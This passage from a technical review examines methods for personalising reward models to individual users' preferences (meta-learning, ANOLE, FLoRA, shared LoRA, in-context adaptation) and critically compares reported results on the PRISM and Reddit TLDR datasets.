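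MAML returns a single set of parameters rather than a posterior, so it has no variance to show which tastes are still uncertain. The system therefore can't compute the information gain of a possible question, and it has no principled way to decide when to stop asking or when to be cautious. A developer who needs an uncertainty estimate has to add one, for example by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

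### Robots that learn new tasks from comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML to adapt a whole reward network. The network has three layers of 256 units and more than 130,000 parameters, none of them reserved for what varies between tasks. They trained it on ten simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a window or pushing a block. Each task had 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons each, which makes 1.5 million in total across the ten tasks, and a program labelled them all using the true reward.

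To learn a new task, the system alternates between asking questions and training the robot's policy. It trains three reward networks and asks about the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. After each batch of answers, it resets the networks to the learned starting point and adapts them to all the answers so far. Because of the reset, every estimate combines the same starting point with all the evidence, so the starting point continues to act as a prior. When Hejna and Sadigh continued training from the latest parameters instead, the robot generally did worse.

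They compared the method with PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch, and gave both methods one-twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE had originally used. This ranged from 200 comparisons for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. The meta-learned version solved almost all of the six new tasks with success rates close to 100%, while PEBBLE failed to learn useful behaviour. Meta-learning reduces the number of questions someone has to answer for each new task, but the 1.5 million comparisons used beforehand are worth collecting only if programs can label them or if many new tasks will follow.

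These smaller budgets made it possible to use human answers. One expert user taught the system four tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons each, which took between 22 minutes and an hour, including policy training. When the networks disagreed most about a question, its two movements often looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions, and on the two Meta-World tasks they drew half of the questions at random. Four users also taught a simulated arm to reach a target with 48 comparisons each. The method beat PEBBLE for all four, but it did worse when fewer than about three-quarters of a user's answers matched the true reward.

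Pretraining can also make adaptation harder. In the door-closing task, PEBBLE made some progress from human answers because a robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh think pretraining hindered the reward model in this case. They expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

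Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, keep the part that varies small. Their method, ANOLE, trains one policy that takes a latent vector z as input, much as variational preference learning (VPL) does, so a new task requires no further training. It then finds the right z as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidate vectors from the prior.
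2. Use a trained predictor to work out how each candidate would answer every possible question.
3. Ask the question that best splits the pool, and count how many answers so far contradict each candidate.
4. After the last question, choose the candidate with the fewest contradictions.

If every answer were correct, the system could discard a candidate after one contradiction, as in a game of twenty questions. People make mistakes, so ANOLE instead gives each candidate a score from information theory called Berlekamp's volume:

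volume(z) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, E − e)

Here n is the number of questions left, E is the number of wrong answers the system allows for, e is the number of contradictions so far, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. The volume counts the ways the remaining errors could occur if z were correct. With ten questions and two errors allowed, every candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After one answer, a candidate that agrees with it has a volume of 46, and one that disagrees has 10. The disagreeing candidate becomes much less plausible but stays in the pool until its third contradiction.

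This comes close to a Bayesian update. If a fifth of all answers are wrong, the odds in favour of the agreeing candidate are 4 to 1 under Bayes' rule and 4.6 to 1 under the volumes. Ten reliable answers can distinguish up to 1,024 candidates, because each answer can halve the total volume. If two answers may be wrong, ten questions can guarantee the right choice among at most 18 candidates (1,024 / 56, rounded down).

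Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated movement tasks, with ten questions per task and a 20% chance that any answer was wrong. At that rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong about a third of the time, which is more errors than the score allows for. ANOLE still did clearly better than a simple binary search, which matched it only when all answers were correct. Even with random questions, the pool of candidates worked better than an encoder that turned the answers directly into z. Ren and colleagues suggest that the encoder couldn't extract enough information from yes-or-no answers, which is consistent with the trouble VPL's encoder had with longer lists of comparisons.

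The new "tasks" in both papers are mostly different goals rather than different people. In ANOLE's tests, a simulated animal has to run forwards or backwards, at a certain speed, or towards a certain place. When people took part, they judged movements against a goal that the researchers had assigned, and answers that departed from it counted as errors (6.2% of answers in ANOLE's human test). Disagreement between people is noise in such experiments, while a personalised system has to learn from it. These goals also differ more sharply than tastes usually do, since one correct answer can settle whether to run forwards or backwards. The results therefore show that training on earlier tasks can reduce the number of comparisons needed for a new one, but not how well MAML or ANOLE would distinguish people whose preferences partly overlap. Researchers also could not collect thousands of comparisons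 from each evaluator, as they did from programs for each variation of a robot task.

### Meta-learning the weights of shared features

Meta Reward Modeling, by Cai and colleagues, combines MAML with a factorised reward and treats each person as a task. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of two shared features. The inner update changes only that person's two weights, and the outer update trains the starting weights and the features. Adaptation therefore changes far fewer parameters than it does in Hejna and Sadigh's network, and a few noisy answers can't change what the features represent.

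In each round of training, the system adapts to 10% of an evaluator's comparisons and is tested on the other 90%. For the Reddit summaries, evaluators had 100 comparisons each, so the system was trained to adapt to ten, but new people later supplied 50. The table of gradient steps shows that a starting point and learning rate that suit ten comparisons don't necessarily suit 50. A posterior doesn't have this problem because it takes the number of comparisons into account.

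The inner update is also cruder than the formula suggests. Cai and colleagues take one step per person and use Adam, an optimisation algorithm whose first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If they restart Adam for each person, every weight goes up or down by a fixed amount (0.001 on PRISM). Two weights can then end up in only four combinations, so the update roughly sorts people into four types. Taking several steps would allow finer distinctions.

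The method's second addition gives more influence to people whom the system predicts badly. Ordinary MAML minimises the average loss, which can leave people with unusual tastes behind. Cai and colleagues multiply each person's query loss by

σ((loss − τ) / γ)

where the threshold τ separates the harder half of the people in the batch from the easier half, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weighting changes. Suppose two people have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, with a threshold of 0.7 between them. The factors are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder person counts one and a half times as much. Stronger emphasis backfired. When the threshold singled out the hardest tenth instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell overall and didn't improve for the hardest people either.

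One likely reason is that a person's loss can be high either because they have consistent but unusual tastes, which the model could learn, or because they answer carelessly, which leaves nothing to learn. The formula emphasises both kinds of people without distinguishing between them.

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured accuracy for new people on PRISM:

| Version | Accuracy |
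|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% |
| Without the emphasis on hard-to-predict people | 64.5% |
| Without shared features (one small network adapted as a whole) | 63.8% |
| Without meta-learning (weights fitted separately for each person) | 63.1% |

Meta-learning has the largest effect, but the differences are small. Across 20 random splits of people into known and new, each figure had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.8 points, so the 0.4-point effect of the emphasis is especially uncertain.

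Without meta-learning, personalised weights predict new people's choices less accurately than the pooled model, which treats everyone alike and reaches 64.2%. With the learned starting point, they are 0.7 points more accurate than the pooled model. The starting point therefore seems to help mainly by preventing the system from overreacting to a few answers, which is also the main purpose of a prior. A Gaussian fitted to the evaluators' weights might do equally well and would also provide a posterior. The ablation doesn't include that comparison, so it shows that some information about the population is better than none, but not that meta-learning is the best way to supply it.

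### Low-rank changes to a whole network

If the shared features miss something a person cares about, no choice of weights on those features can add it. Methods that change the network itself can learn the missing feature, but they risk damaging what the network already does well.

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in *FLoRA*, using robots that already knew a task and had to learn a style of doing it. In one example, a robot arm could already close a drawer, and a simulated user wanted it to approach from the right. After ordinary training on 200 comparisons, the reward network gave high scores only to a narrow range of movements. An arm trained on this reward avoided the left side but might push against the table instead of the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this "catastrophic reward forgetting".

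Their remedy uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large networks cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

In FLoRA, the product of A and B has a rank of 16. For a layer that connects 256 units to 256 others, A and B together contain 8,192 numbers, one-eighth as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until the person answers a question.

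The table compares FLoRA with retraining the whole reward network. The scores are total rewards, so higher is better, and their scales differ between tasks.

| Task and number of comparisons | Original task, FLoRA | Original task, full retraining | New style, FLoRA | New style, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer, 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Closing a drawer, 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.9 | −10.7 |
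| Walking, 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Walking, 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |

Marta and colleagues tested 12 combinations of task and number of comparisons. FLoRA preserved the original task better in all 12 and learned the new style better in eight. Three of the four exceptions used the smallest sets of comparisons, where a restricted update seems to protect the old behaviour partly by adapting less. This pattern is tentative because the averages come from only five runs and some vary widely.

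Another experiment used a four-legged robot that follows a person and had to learn to stay on one side. The robot succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with FLoRA and in 10% with full retraining. Programs supplied the preferences in these experiments as well, so the results don't show how well FLoRA adapts to the varied tastes of real users.

The term "low-rank" can be misleading here because it describes different things in the two methods. In a factorised reward model, it describes how people differ, which the model learns from many evaluators. FLoRA limits the rank of the change to a network's weights, but its matrix A starts with random values and uses no information about other people. It therefore limits how much a person's answers can change the model without indicating which changes are likely. As a prior, FLoRA provides a starting point and a restriction, but neither contains information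 about how people differ.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adds that information by letting everyone's LoRA updates share a component. Sharing one of the two thin matrices, for instance, would limit all personal updates to directions that training had found useful for many people. The paper proves guarantees on how much data the method needs, without assuming that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features. On summaries of Reddit posts, the method predicted 74.65% of choices with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the smaller GPT-J, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

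These gains of about one point come with many more parameters for each person. For a layer that connects 4,096 units to 4,096 others, even one thin matrix of rank 8 has 32,768 entries. A new person's ten answers can't determine that many numbers, so what the system learns about that person depends heavily on the starting point and on when training stops.

### Putting the answers in the input

The last group of methods, called in-context adaptation, changes no parameters for a new person. The system adds the person's earlier comparisons to the model's input, and the model uses them to predict the next choice or write the next response. VPL's encoder works similarly, but it first compresses the comparisons into a latent vector.

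Cai and colleagues describe several versions. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to predict a preference from numerical descriptions of earlier preferences. Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO) combines meta-learning with training a language model directly on comparisons, so it personalises responses without a separate reward model. SynthesizeMe has a language model reason about someone's past choices and write a description of that person, which then guides the model's judgements.

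Training such a model on many people is also a way to learn a prior. Suppose each training example consists of some of an evaluator's answers followed by another of their choices, and training minimises the usual loss on that last choice. The prediction with the lowest possible loss is then

P(next choice | earlier answers) = ∫ σ(w · Δ) p(w | earlier answers) dw

if the population follows the Bradley-Terry model. This is the prediction that Bayes' rule gives after averaging over everything the person might want. In the earlier population, where 80% of people like length and 20% dislike it, an ideally trained model would predict a 39% chance of the longer response after one choice of the shorter one. That matches the mixture of two types and beats the single Gaussian, although nobody told the model that there are two types.

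A real network only approximates this ideal and may fail on combinations of answers that were rare in training. It also provides no weights that a developer could inspect or pass to a method such as generalised policy improvement. The input also has a maximum length. When Cai and colleagues tested how accuracy grows with more answers, they had to leave out SynthesizeMe because the examples no longer fitted.

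A general-purpose chatbot can also try to adapt to a new person without any training on preferences. In their simulation with 13 text properties, Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons from each of 500 new people and asked which response the person would prefer in another pair. Both models did no better than chance. With the same ten answers, the reward-feature model reached about 70% accuracy, while the refitted pooled model and the small adaptive networks described earlier brought no gain.

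Besides the ten answers, the reward-feature model had learned from 192,000 judgements by 60 evaluators drawn from the same population, so the test only partly compares how the two methods use those answers. The chatbots had no information about that population, and their general knowledge of what makes a good answer did little to help them predict the choices of people who care about alliteration or the share of vowels. Even the pooled model's 62.6% depended on knowing the majority's tastes. GPO and FSPO address the chatbots' lack of information by training on other people's preferences first.

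The result is also dated, since both chatbots are from 2024 and newer models may well infer more from ten examples. But better reasoning wouldn't reveal which tastes are common in an unfamiliar population, so a fair test of a current model would give it comparisons from some evaluators, either in its input or in training.

When neither method has a data advantage, the two can perform about equally well. Barreto and colleagues recreated VPL's published test on known evaluators as closely as they could, and the reward-feature model scored 61.61%, compared with 61.49% for VPL.

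The table compares the main designs. The parameter counts come from the experiments described, and the last two columns are based partly on how the methods work rather than on direct tests.

| Method | Shared by everyone | Updated for each person or task | Parameters updated | Uncertainty estimate | As answers accumulate | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised reward with a fitted prior | Features, population mean and covariance | Weights | 6 to 32 | Posterior covariance | Approaches the person's true weights if the features can express them | The features miss something the person cares about |
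| Meta Reward Modeling | Features and starting weights | Weights | 2 | None | Improves, but the number and size of the steps limit it | Too little adaptation for unusual people |
| Few-Shot Preference Learning | Starting point of a reward network | Whole network | More than 130,000 | Disagreement among three networks | Refits to all answers from the same starting point | The new task is unlike earlier ones |
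| ANOLE | Policy, preference predictor and prior over goals | Choice of one latent vector | One vector | Volume of the remaining candidates | Narrows the pool to one candidate | The right candidate isn't in the pool, or too many answers are wrong |
| FLoRA | Original reward network | Low-rank addition | 8,192 per hidden layer | None | Learns the style better and still protects the original task | Too little adaptation from few answers |
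| Shared LoRA | Base model and part of the addition | Rest of the addition | Thousands per layer | None | Can fit finer differences than a few weights can | Overfits a short list of answers |
| In-context adaptation | Whole model | Only the input | 0 | Implicit in the predicted probabilities | Improves until the input is full or longer than in training | Ignores the examples, or lacks information about the population |

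## Results with real people

Most of the experiments described so far used programs or language models to simulate people. Real people contradict themselves more often, and nobody knows in advance how many tastes they have or whether a weighted sum of features can describe those tastes. Two public datasets, PRISM and Reddit TLDR, record which real person made each choice, and one small study asked volunteers to judge answers adapted to them.

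### What the two datasets test

In the PRISM dataset, roughly 1,500 participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and gave feedback on the responses. Bose et al. and Cai et al. used this dataset to test personalised reward models. Both teams removed participants with fewer than six conversations, which left about 1,290 people. They trained on a random half of these people and treated the other half as new. They also split each person's data into one half for learning and one for testing. Bose et al. count fewer than four comparisons per person in the learning half.

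Reddit TLDR has far fewer people and far more data on each. An annotator reads a Reddit post and two summaries, then chooses the better summary. Forty annotators made at least 50 of these comparisons, averaging almost 4,000 each. Both teams trained on 20 annotators, with 100 or 150 comparisons from each, and adapted to the other 20 using 50 from each. That leaves almost 2,000 comparisons per person for testing.

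PRISM mainly tests the prior. Four answers reveal little about a new person, so a system has to rely on what it learned from the other 640 or so participants. TLDR better tests how well a system can estimate one person's tastes. Fifty answers reveal much more, and 2,000 test choices are enough to measure accuracy for that person to within a percentage point or two. But 20 evaluators are too few to learn a detailed population distribution, and personal taste probably matters less in this task, since a good summary has to match the post whoever reads it.

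Language models simulated the participants' choices in PReF's tests on PRISM, so these aren't results with real people. Shenfeld and colleagues also gave a chatbot the instructions that the real participants had written for it. A language model judged the resulting answers better than unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five simulated choices.

### Conflicting results for LoRe

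The two teams used nearly the same setup but got very different results. The table shows accuracy for new people, with 100 TLDR comparisons from each evaluator.

| Method | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | TLDR, Bose and colleagues | TLDR, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, unchanged | 57.3% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Pooled model | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
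| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 66.2% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 64.9% | not tested | 69.0% |

On PRISM, LoRe scores ten points higher than the pooled model in tests by the team that developed it, but about one point lower in the other team's tests. Random variation can't explain the difference between the two teams' results, because both teams averaged over 20 random splits, and each model's score varied by only about one point between splits.

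Filtering and splitting are also unlikely explanations, because both teams used the same cut-offs and their PRISM samples differ by one person (1,286 against 1,287). Both teams also cite Skywork-Reward, a series of openly available reward models, as the source of their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each prompt and response).

But the two teams' setups differed before either team trained anything. The Skywork model in the top row of the table had no further training, yet its average score over all 40 TLDR annotators was 56.8% in one paper and 62.6% in the other. With about 75,000 test choices, sampling error should be around 0.2 points, so the teams must have used different releases of the model, formatted the text differently or prepared the comparisons differently. Whatever the cause, it matters more than personalisation does, since Cai and colleagues' pooled model is more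 accurate on TLDR than Bose and colleagues' LoRe.

This difference doesn't explain LoRe's fall on PRISM, because Cai and colleagues' unchanged model is slightly better than Bose and colleagues', while their version of LoRe is eight points worse. Tuning is a more likely cause. Bose and colleagues chose LoRe's number of basis functions by cross-validation, from values between 2 and 50, and ran VPL and PAL with their published settings, except for PAL's number of prototypes. Cai and colleagues chose the number of training rounds for their own method on held-out data but don't say how they tuned LoRe. Each team's own method came first in its paper.

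The lower figure for LoRe probably doesn't come from a simple mistake in running it. Cai and colleagues got the same score, 63.1%, when they removed the learned starting point from Meta Reward Modeling, which left a design much like LoRe's. But both versions used the same prepared data, so any problem with that data would affect both.

The papers also disagree about how much VPL improves as a new person gives more answers. Bose and colleagues found that it hardly improved, while Cai and colleagues found that it improved steadily, as did every other method they tested, and that it did better than LoRe when answers were scarce.

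Both teams found that LoRe beats the pooled model on TLDR, by 6.2 points for Bose and colleagues and 0.8 for Cai and colleagues. The larger lead is partly due to a weak pooled model. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per evaluator from 100 to 150, their pooled model gained 4.3 points on new people and LoRe gained only 0.5, which cut the lead to 2.4 points. With 100 comparisons per evaluator, the pooled model evidently had too little data to learn what the evaluators agreed on.

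### How large the gain is for new people

Cai and colleagues' method also has a smaller lead than the reported improvements of 1.1% on PRISM and 1.5% on TLDR suggest. Those figures are relative improvements over the best competing methods, not percentage points. They also come from a second run that used embeddings from a newer Skywork model, which the competing methods didn't have. The newer embeddings raised the method's accuracy from 64.9% to 65.2% on PRISM and from 69.0% to 69.6% on TLDR.

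With the older embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling leads the best alternative by 0.4 points on each dataset, and the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TLDR. Cai and colleagues mark only the results with newer embeddings as significantly better than the best alternative, and they don't report results for a pooled model trained on those embeddings. They note that earlier work on SynthesizeMe found that personalisation fails when each person gives little feedback.

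For new PRISM participants, the published gain from personalisation with the same method ranges from about minus one point to plus ten. Running both teams' code on the same prepared files would show whether the data or the tuning explains the difference. Until someone does that, it would be unwise to plan a product around the ten-point gain. The evidence from TLDR for a gain of about one point after 50 answers is firmer.

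A one-point gain in accuracy may still be a large share of the possible improvement. Suppose people pick the response they generally prefer only 75% of the time, because they are tired or don't care much. No model could then exceed 75% accuracy. Researchers could estimate this limit by asking people some questions twice. At 75%, the two answers would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Without repeated questions, we can't tell whether a model with 65% accuracy misses most of people's tastes or is close to the limit.

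Prediction accuracy is also only a proxy for what users care about. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use their reward model to generate text or ask anyone to judge the results.

### PReF's study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues did ask people to judge adapted answers. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT who worked in science and technology. The study used PReF features learned from the simulated people in the Attributes dataset, and each volunteer went through the same steps:

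1. The volunteer compares 15 pairs of answers selected by PReF, which then estimates their weights.
2. For each of 15 further prompts, GPT-4o writes a short baseline answer.
3. GPT-4o revises the baseline many times, following different random traits such as "formal" or "enthusiastic", and PReF selects the revision that best matches the volunteer's weights.
4. The volunteer chooses between the selected revision and the baseline, or chooses neither, which counts as a tie.

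The volunteers saw all 30 comparisons as one task and didn't know that the second half was a test. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

The width of that interval suggests that the volunteers differed a lot. If all 420 judgements were independent, the interval would be about 4.5 points either way, half the reported width. The reported width makes sense if Shenfeld and colleagues treated each volunteer's win rate as one observation and those rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With fifteen judgements per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, which leaves a real spread of roughly 20 points between people.

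The individual results fit this estimate. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. (This breakdown covers 25 people, not 28.) Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the features, which come from only seven pairs of traits, may not include anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

The study can't show how much of the 67% comes from fitting the answers to each person. PReF chose each personalised answer from a large pool of revisions, while the baseline was GPT-4o's first attempt. Revising the baseline instead of writing a new answer helps to keep the content similar, but the revised answer might be better for everybody. Shenfeld and colleagues report no control in which PReF selected the revisions using a pooled reward or another volunteer's weights.

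Personal fit added nothing if revisions selected with the volunteers' average weights would also win 67% of the time, and seven points if they would win only 60%. The spread between volunteers is compatible with either case, because it could appear even if everyone had received lively, informal answers. Volunteers who like that style would have chosen them almost every time, and those who don't mind either way would have chosen them about half the time.

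A better design would ask each volunteer to choose between a revision selected with their own weights and one selected with someone else's, without saying which is which. Both answers would then have had the same amount of editing. The study provides some evidence that features learned from simulated people are useful for real ones, since choosing revisions by features unrelated to the volunteers' preferences would be little better than choosing at random. But the study didn't test random revisions, which might also have beaten the baseline.

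### Reward models in place of groups of people

In a test that falls between simulation and real choices, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models in place of people. Each of these models learned from many people's choices, so it roughly represents a group's average opinion. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the pooled model and a model that fits personal weights to the pooled model's features.

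The selection of test pairs explains part of this success. On every pair, at least three models disagreed with the majority. With eight models, at most five can then agree, so always predicting the majority's choice is right at most 62.5% of the time on average. With ten models, the limit is 70%. The test therefore measures how well the method handles disagreement, but not how often disagreement occurs. If such pairs came up in one conversation out of ten, the overall gain would be much smaller.

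Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with individual people, because averaging within each group has probably removed some of the disagreement. That is plausible, but individuals are less consistent than reward models, which give the same answer every time. Reward models may also differ for reasons unrelated to taste, such as their size or errors in their training. An adaptive model that learns to predict one reward model's errors would score well on this test without learning anything about people.

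### The people with the lowest accuracy

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some people, so Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the tenth, fifth and half of new participants for whom it was lowest. On PRISM, their method scored 37.9% for the lowest tenth, worse than guessing. Other methods scored even lower, which the researchers interpret as a sign that those methods handle unusual preferences poorly.

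But when tests are short, some people will score low by chance, so selecting the lowest scorers guarantees a low figure. If the model had the same 64.9% chance of predicting any choice by any person, about one person in eight would still score 25% or less on four test comparisons. The table shows what chance alone would produce, using the binomial distribution.

| Test comparisons per person | Lowest tenth | Lowest fifth | Lowest half |
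|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.2% | 32.2% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 37.2% | 43.6% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 45.9% | 49.8% | 56.5% |
| Reported by Cai and colleagues | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

If each person was tested on ten comparisons, chance alone would reproduce all three reported figures to within a point. Cai and colleagues don't state the number, but ten is plausible because they tested on half of each person's data, or about three conversations, and each conversation can include several choices. If ten is right, these results show no sign of a badly served group. If the number was 20, chance would explain 19 of the 27 points between the average and the lowest tenth, and the other eight would reflect real differences between people.

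The number is unlikely to be as low as four, because chance alone would then push the lowest tenth down to about 21%. But Bose and colleagues count fewer than four comparisons per person in the half they used for learning, so the two teams may have extracted different numbers of comparisons from the same conversations. This could be one reason their results conflict.

Even if chance can explain the figures, the method may serve some people better than others. If true accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of five points, the lowest tenth would score only about one point lower on a ten-comparison test than if everyone had the same true accuracy. The test is too short to detect variation of that size.

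Comparing methods on the same people is more informative, because chance affects every method in much the same way. The learned starting point raised accuracy by 1.8 points both on average and for the lowest tenth, so it helped the people at the bottom no more than average. Giving more influence to hard-to-predict people during training added 0.4 points on average and 0.7 for the lowest tenth. The score for the lowest tenth had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 points across splits, so the difference may not be real.

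Researchers could avoid the selection problem by splitting each person's test comparisons in two, using one part to identify the people with the lowest accuracy and the other to measure their accuracy. If the low scores came from chance, the same people would score close to 65% on the second part. TLDR is better suited to this question because its tests are so long that chance alone would put the lowest tenth only about two points below the average. But a tenth of its 20 new annotators is two people, too few to show what kind of person the system serves badly.

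### People unlike the evaluators

The experiments on PRISM and TLDR provide little evidence about people whose tastes the evaluators didn't share. Both teams divided people at random, so the new people differed from the evaluators only by chance. A harder test would be to train without any PRISM participants from one region and then adapt to them. Barreto and colleagues simulated a mismatch between evaluators and new people, but their evaluators still varied along all 13 dimensions of taste, so that test doesn't cover tastes that the features can't represent.

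It is hard to detect when a system's features don't fit someone's preferences. Suppose the system usually predicts 65% of a person's choices correctly, but only 50% for people whose preferences its features can't represent. Distinguishing these two cases with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 115 answers. Ten answers from a new user are too few to reveal the problem, though a developer could detect it for a whole group by combining many people's answers.

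The safest remedy is to start new people with a reward close to the pooled one and move away from it only as evidence accumulates. Cai and colleagues' learned starting point produced a small gain on PRISM, which gives this some support. But the pooled reward may also be a poor fit for someone the features can't represent.

More of the model could be adapted to people who give many answers, as in FLoRA. However, FLoRA's tests used simulated preferences, and adapting a whole small network lowered accuracy on PRISM. Cai and colleagues suggest that adapting a whole model could still increase its capacity for personalisation if training remains stable, but they haven't tested this.

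A developer can also weight the evaluators to match the mix of users. Suppose a group makes up 30% of users but only ten of 100 evaluators. Counting each of these ten people three times and each of the others 0.78 times gives the fitted prior the right proportions. It also makes the prior less precise, because the weighted sample is only as informative as about 69 equally weighted evaluators. Reweighting also can't add a preference that none of the ten people has. For example, no weighting could make PReF's volunteers, 28 researchers from two universities, represent the public.

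### Tastes that depend on the situation

Someone may want short responses at work and long ones when learning a language. If they answer the same number of preference questions about each, their answers cancel out, like the inconsistent answers about warmth in the earlier example, and the system treats them as indifferent to length. If all the questions are about work, the system will infer with high confidence that they prefer short responses, and will give them short ones for language learning too.

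A factorised reward can in principle represent preferences that vary with the prompt, because its features depend on the prompt as well as the response. One feature could score length in technical questions and another could score it elsewhere. But each extra distinction adds parameters that the system has to estimate from the same few answers.

A hierarchical prior can limit this cost by dividing each weight into a general part and a part specific to the situation:

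weight in this situation = general weight + departure for this situation

Suppose the general weight has a variance of 1 between people, and the departures have a variance of 0.25. The weights in two situations then have a correlation of 0.8. If someone's answers about work show a weight 2 above average, the best guess for another situation is 1.6 above average. If the departures also have a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the best guess falls to 1 above average. The system can therefore carry over as much from one situation to another as the evaluators' behaviour justifies.

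Estimating these variances requires evaluators who answer in several situations. PRISM might be suitable because each participant held several conversations. Researchers could adapt a model to a participant's choices in one conversation, then compare its accuracy on that person's other conversations about the same topic and about different topics. Bose et al. and Cai et al. report accuracies averaged over topics, which don't show how well preferences carry over from one topic to another. TLDR would be less useful because every question concerns the same task.

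### Tastes that change over time

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes preferences stay the same, and that existing benchmarks mostly record them at one moment. Good accuracy on PRISM or TLDR therefore doesn't show how a personal reward would perform a year later.

One standard remedy is to let the system become less certain as time passes. In the earlier example about warmth, ten informative answers reduced the variance of a person's weight from 1 to 0.09. Suppose the developer adds 0.05 to the variance each month to allow for change. After six months, it will have grown to 0.39. A new answer that would have moved the estimate by 0.08 can then move it by 0.28, more than three times as far. If the person's tastes haven't changed, though, the added variance makes the estimate noisier, and the system has to ask more questions.

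The right rate of forgetting depends on how fast people's preferences change, which only repeated measurements can show. Someone who chooses a warm response in March and a cold one in June may have changed their mind, been judging a conversation about something different, or not been paying attention. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same pairs twice in one session and again months later, in more than one situation.

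The system may also cause some of the change. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward learned from someone's past feedback could reinforce their biases and exaggerate their preferences. They suggest constraints that encourage variety but haven't tested any. Continuing to show some responses that the current estimate doesn't favour, as recommended earlier for correcting errors, would also help to distinguish a real change in taste from a lack of alternatives.
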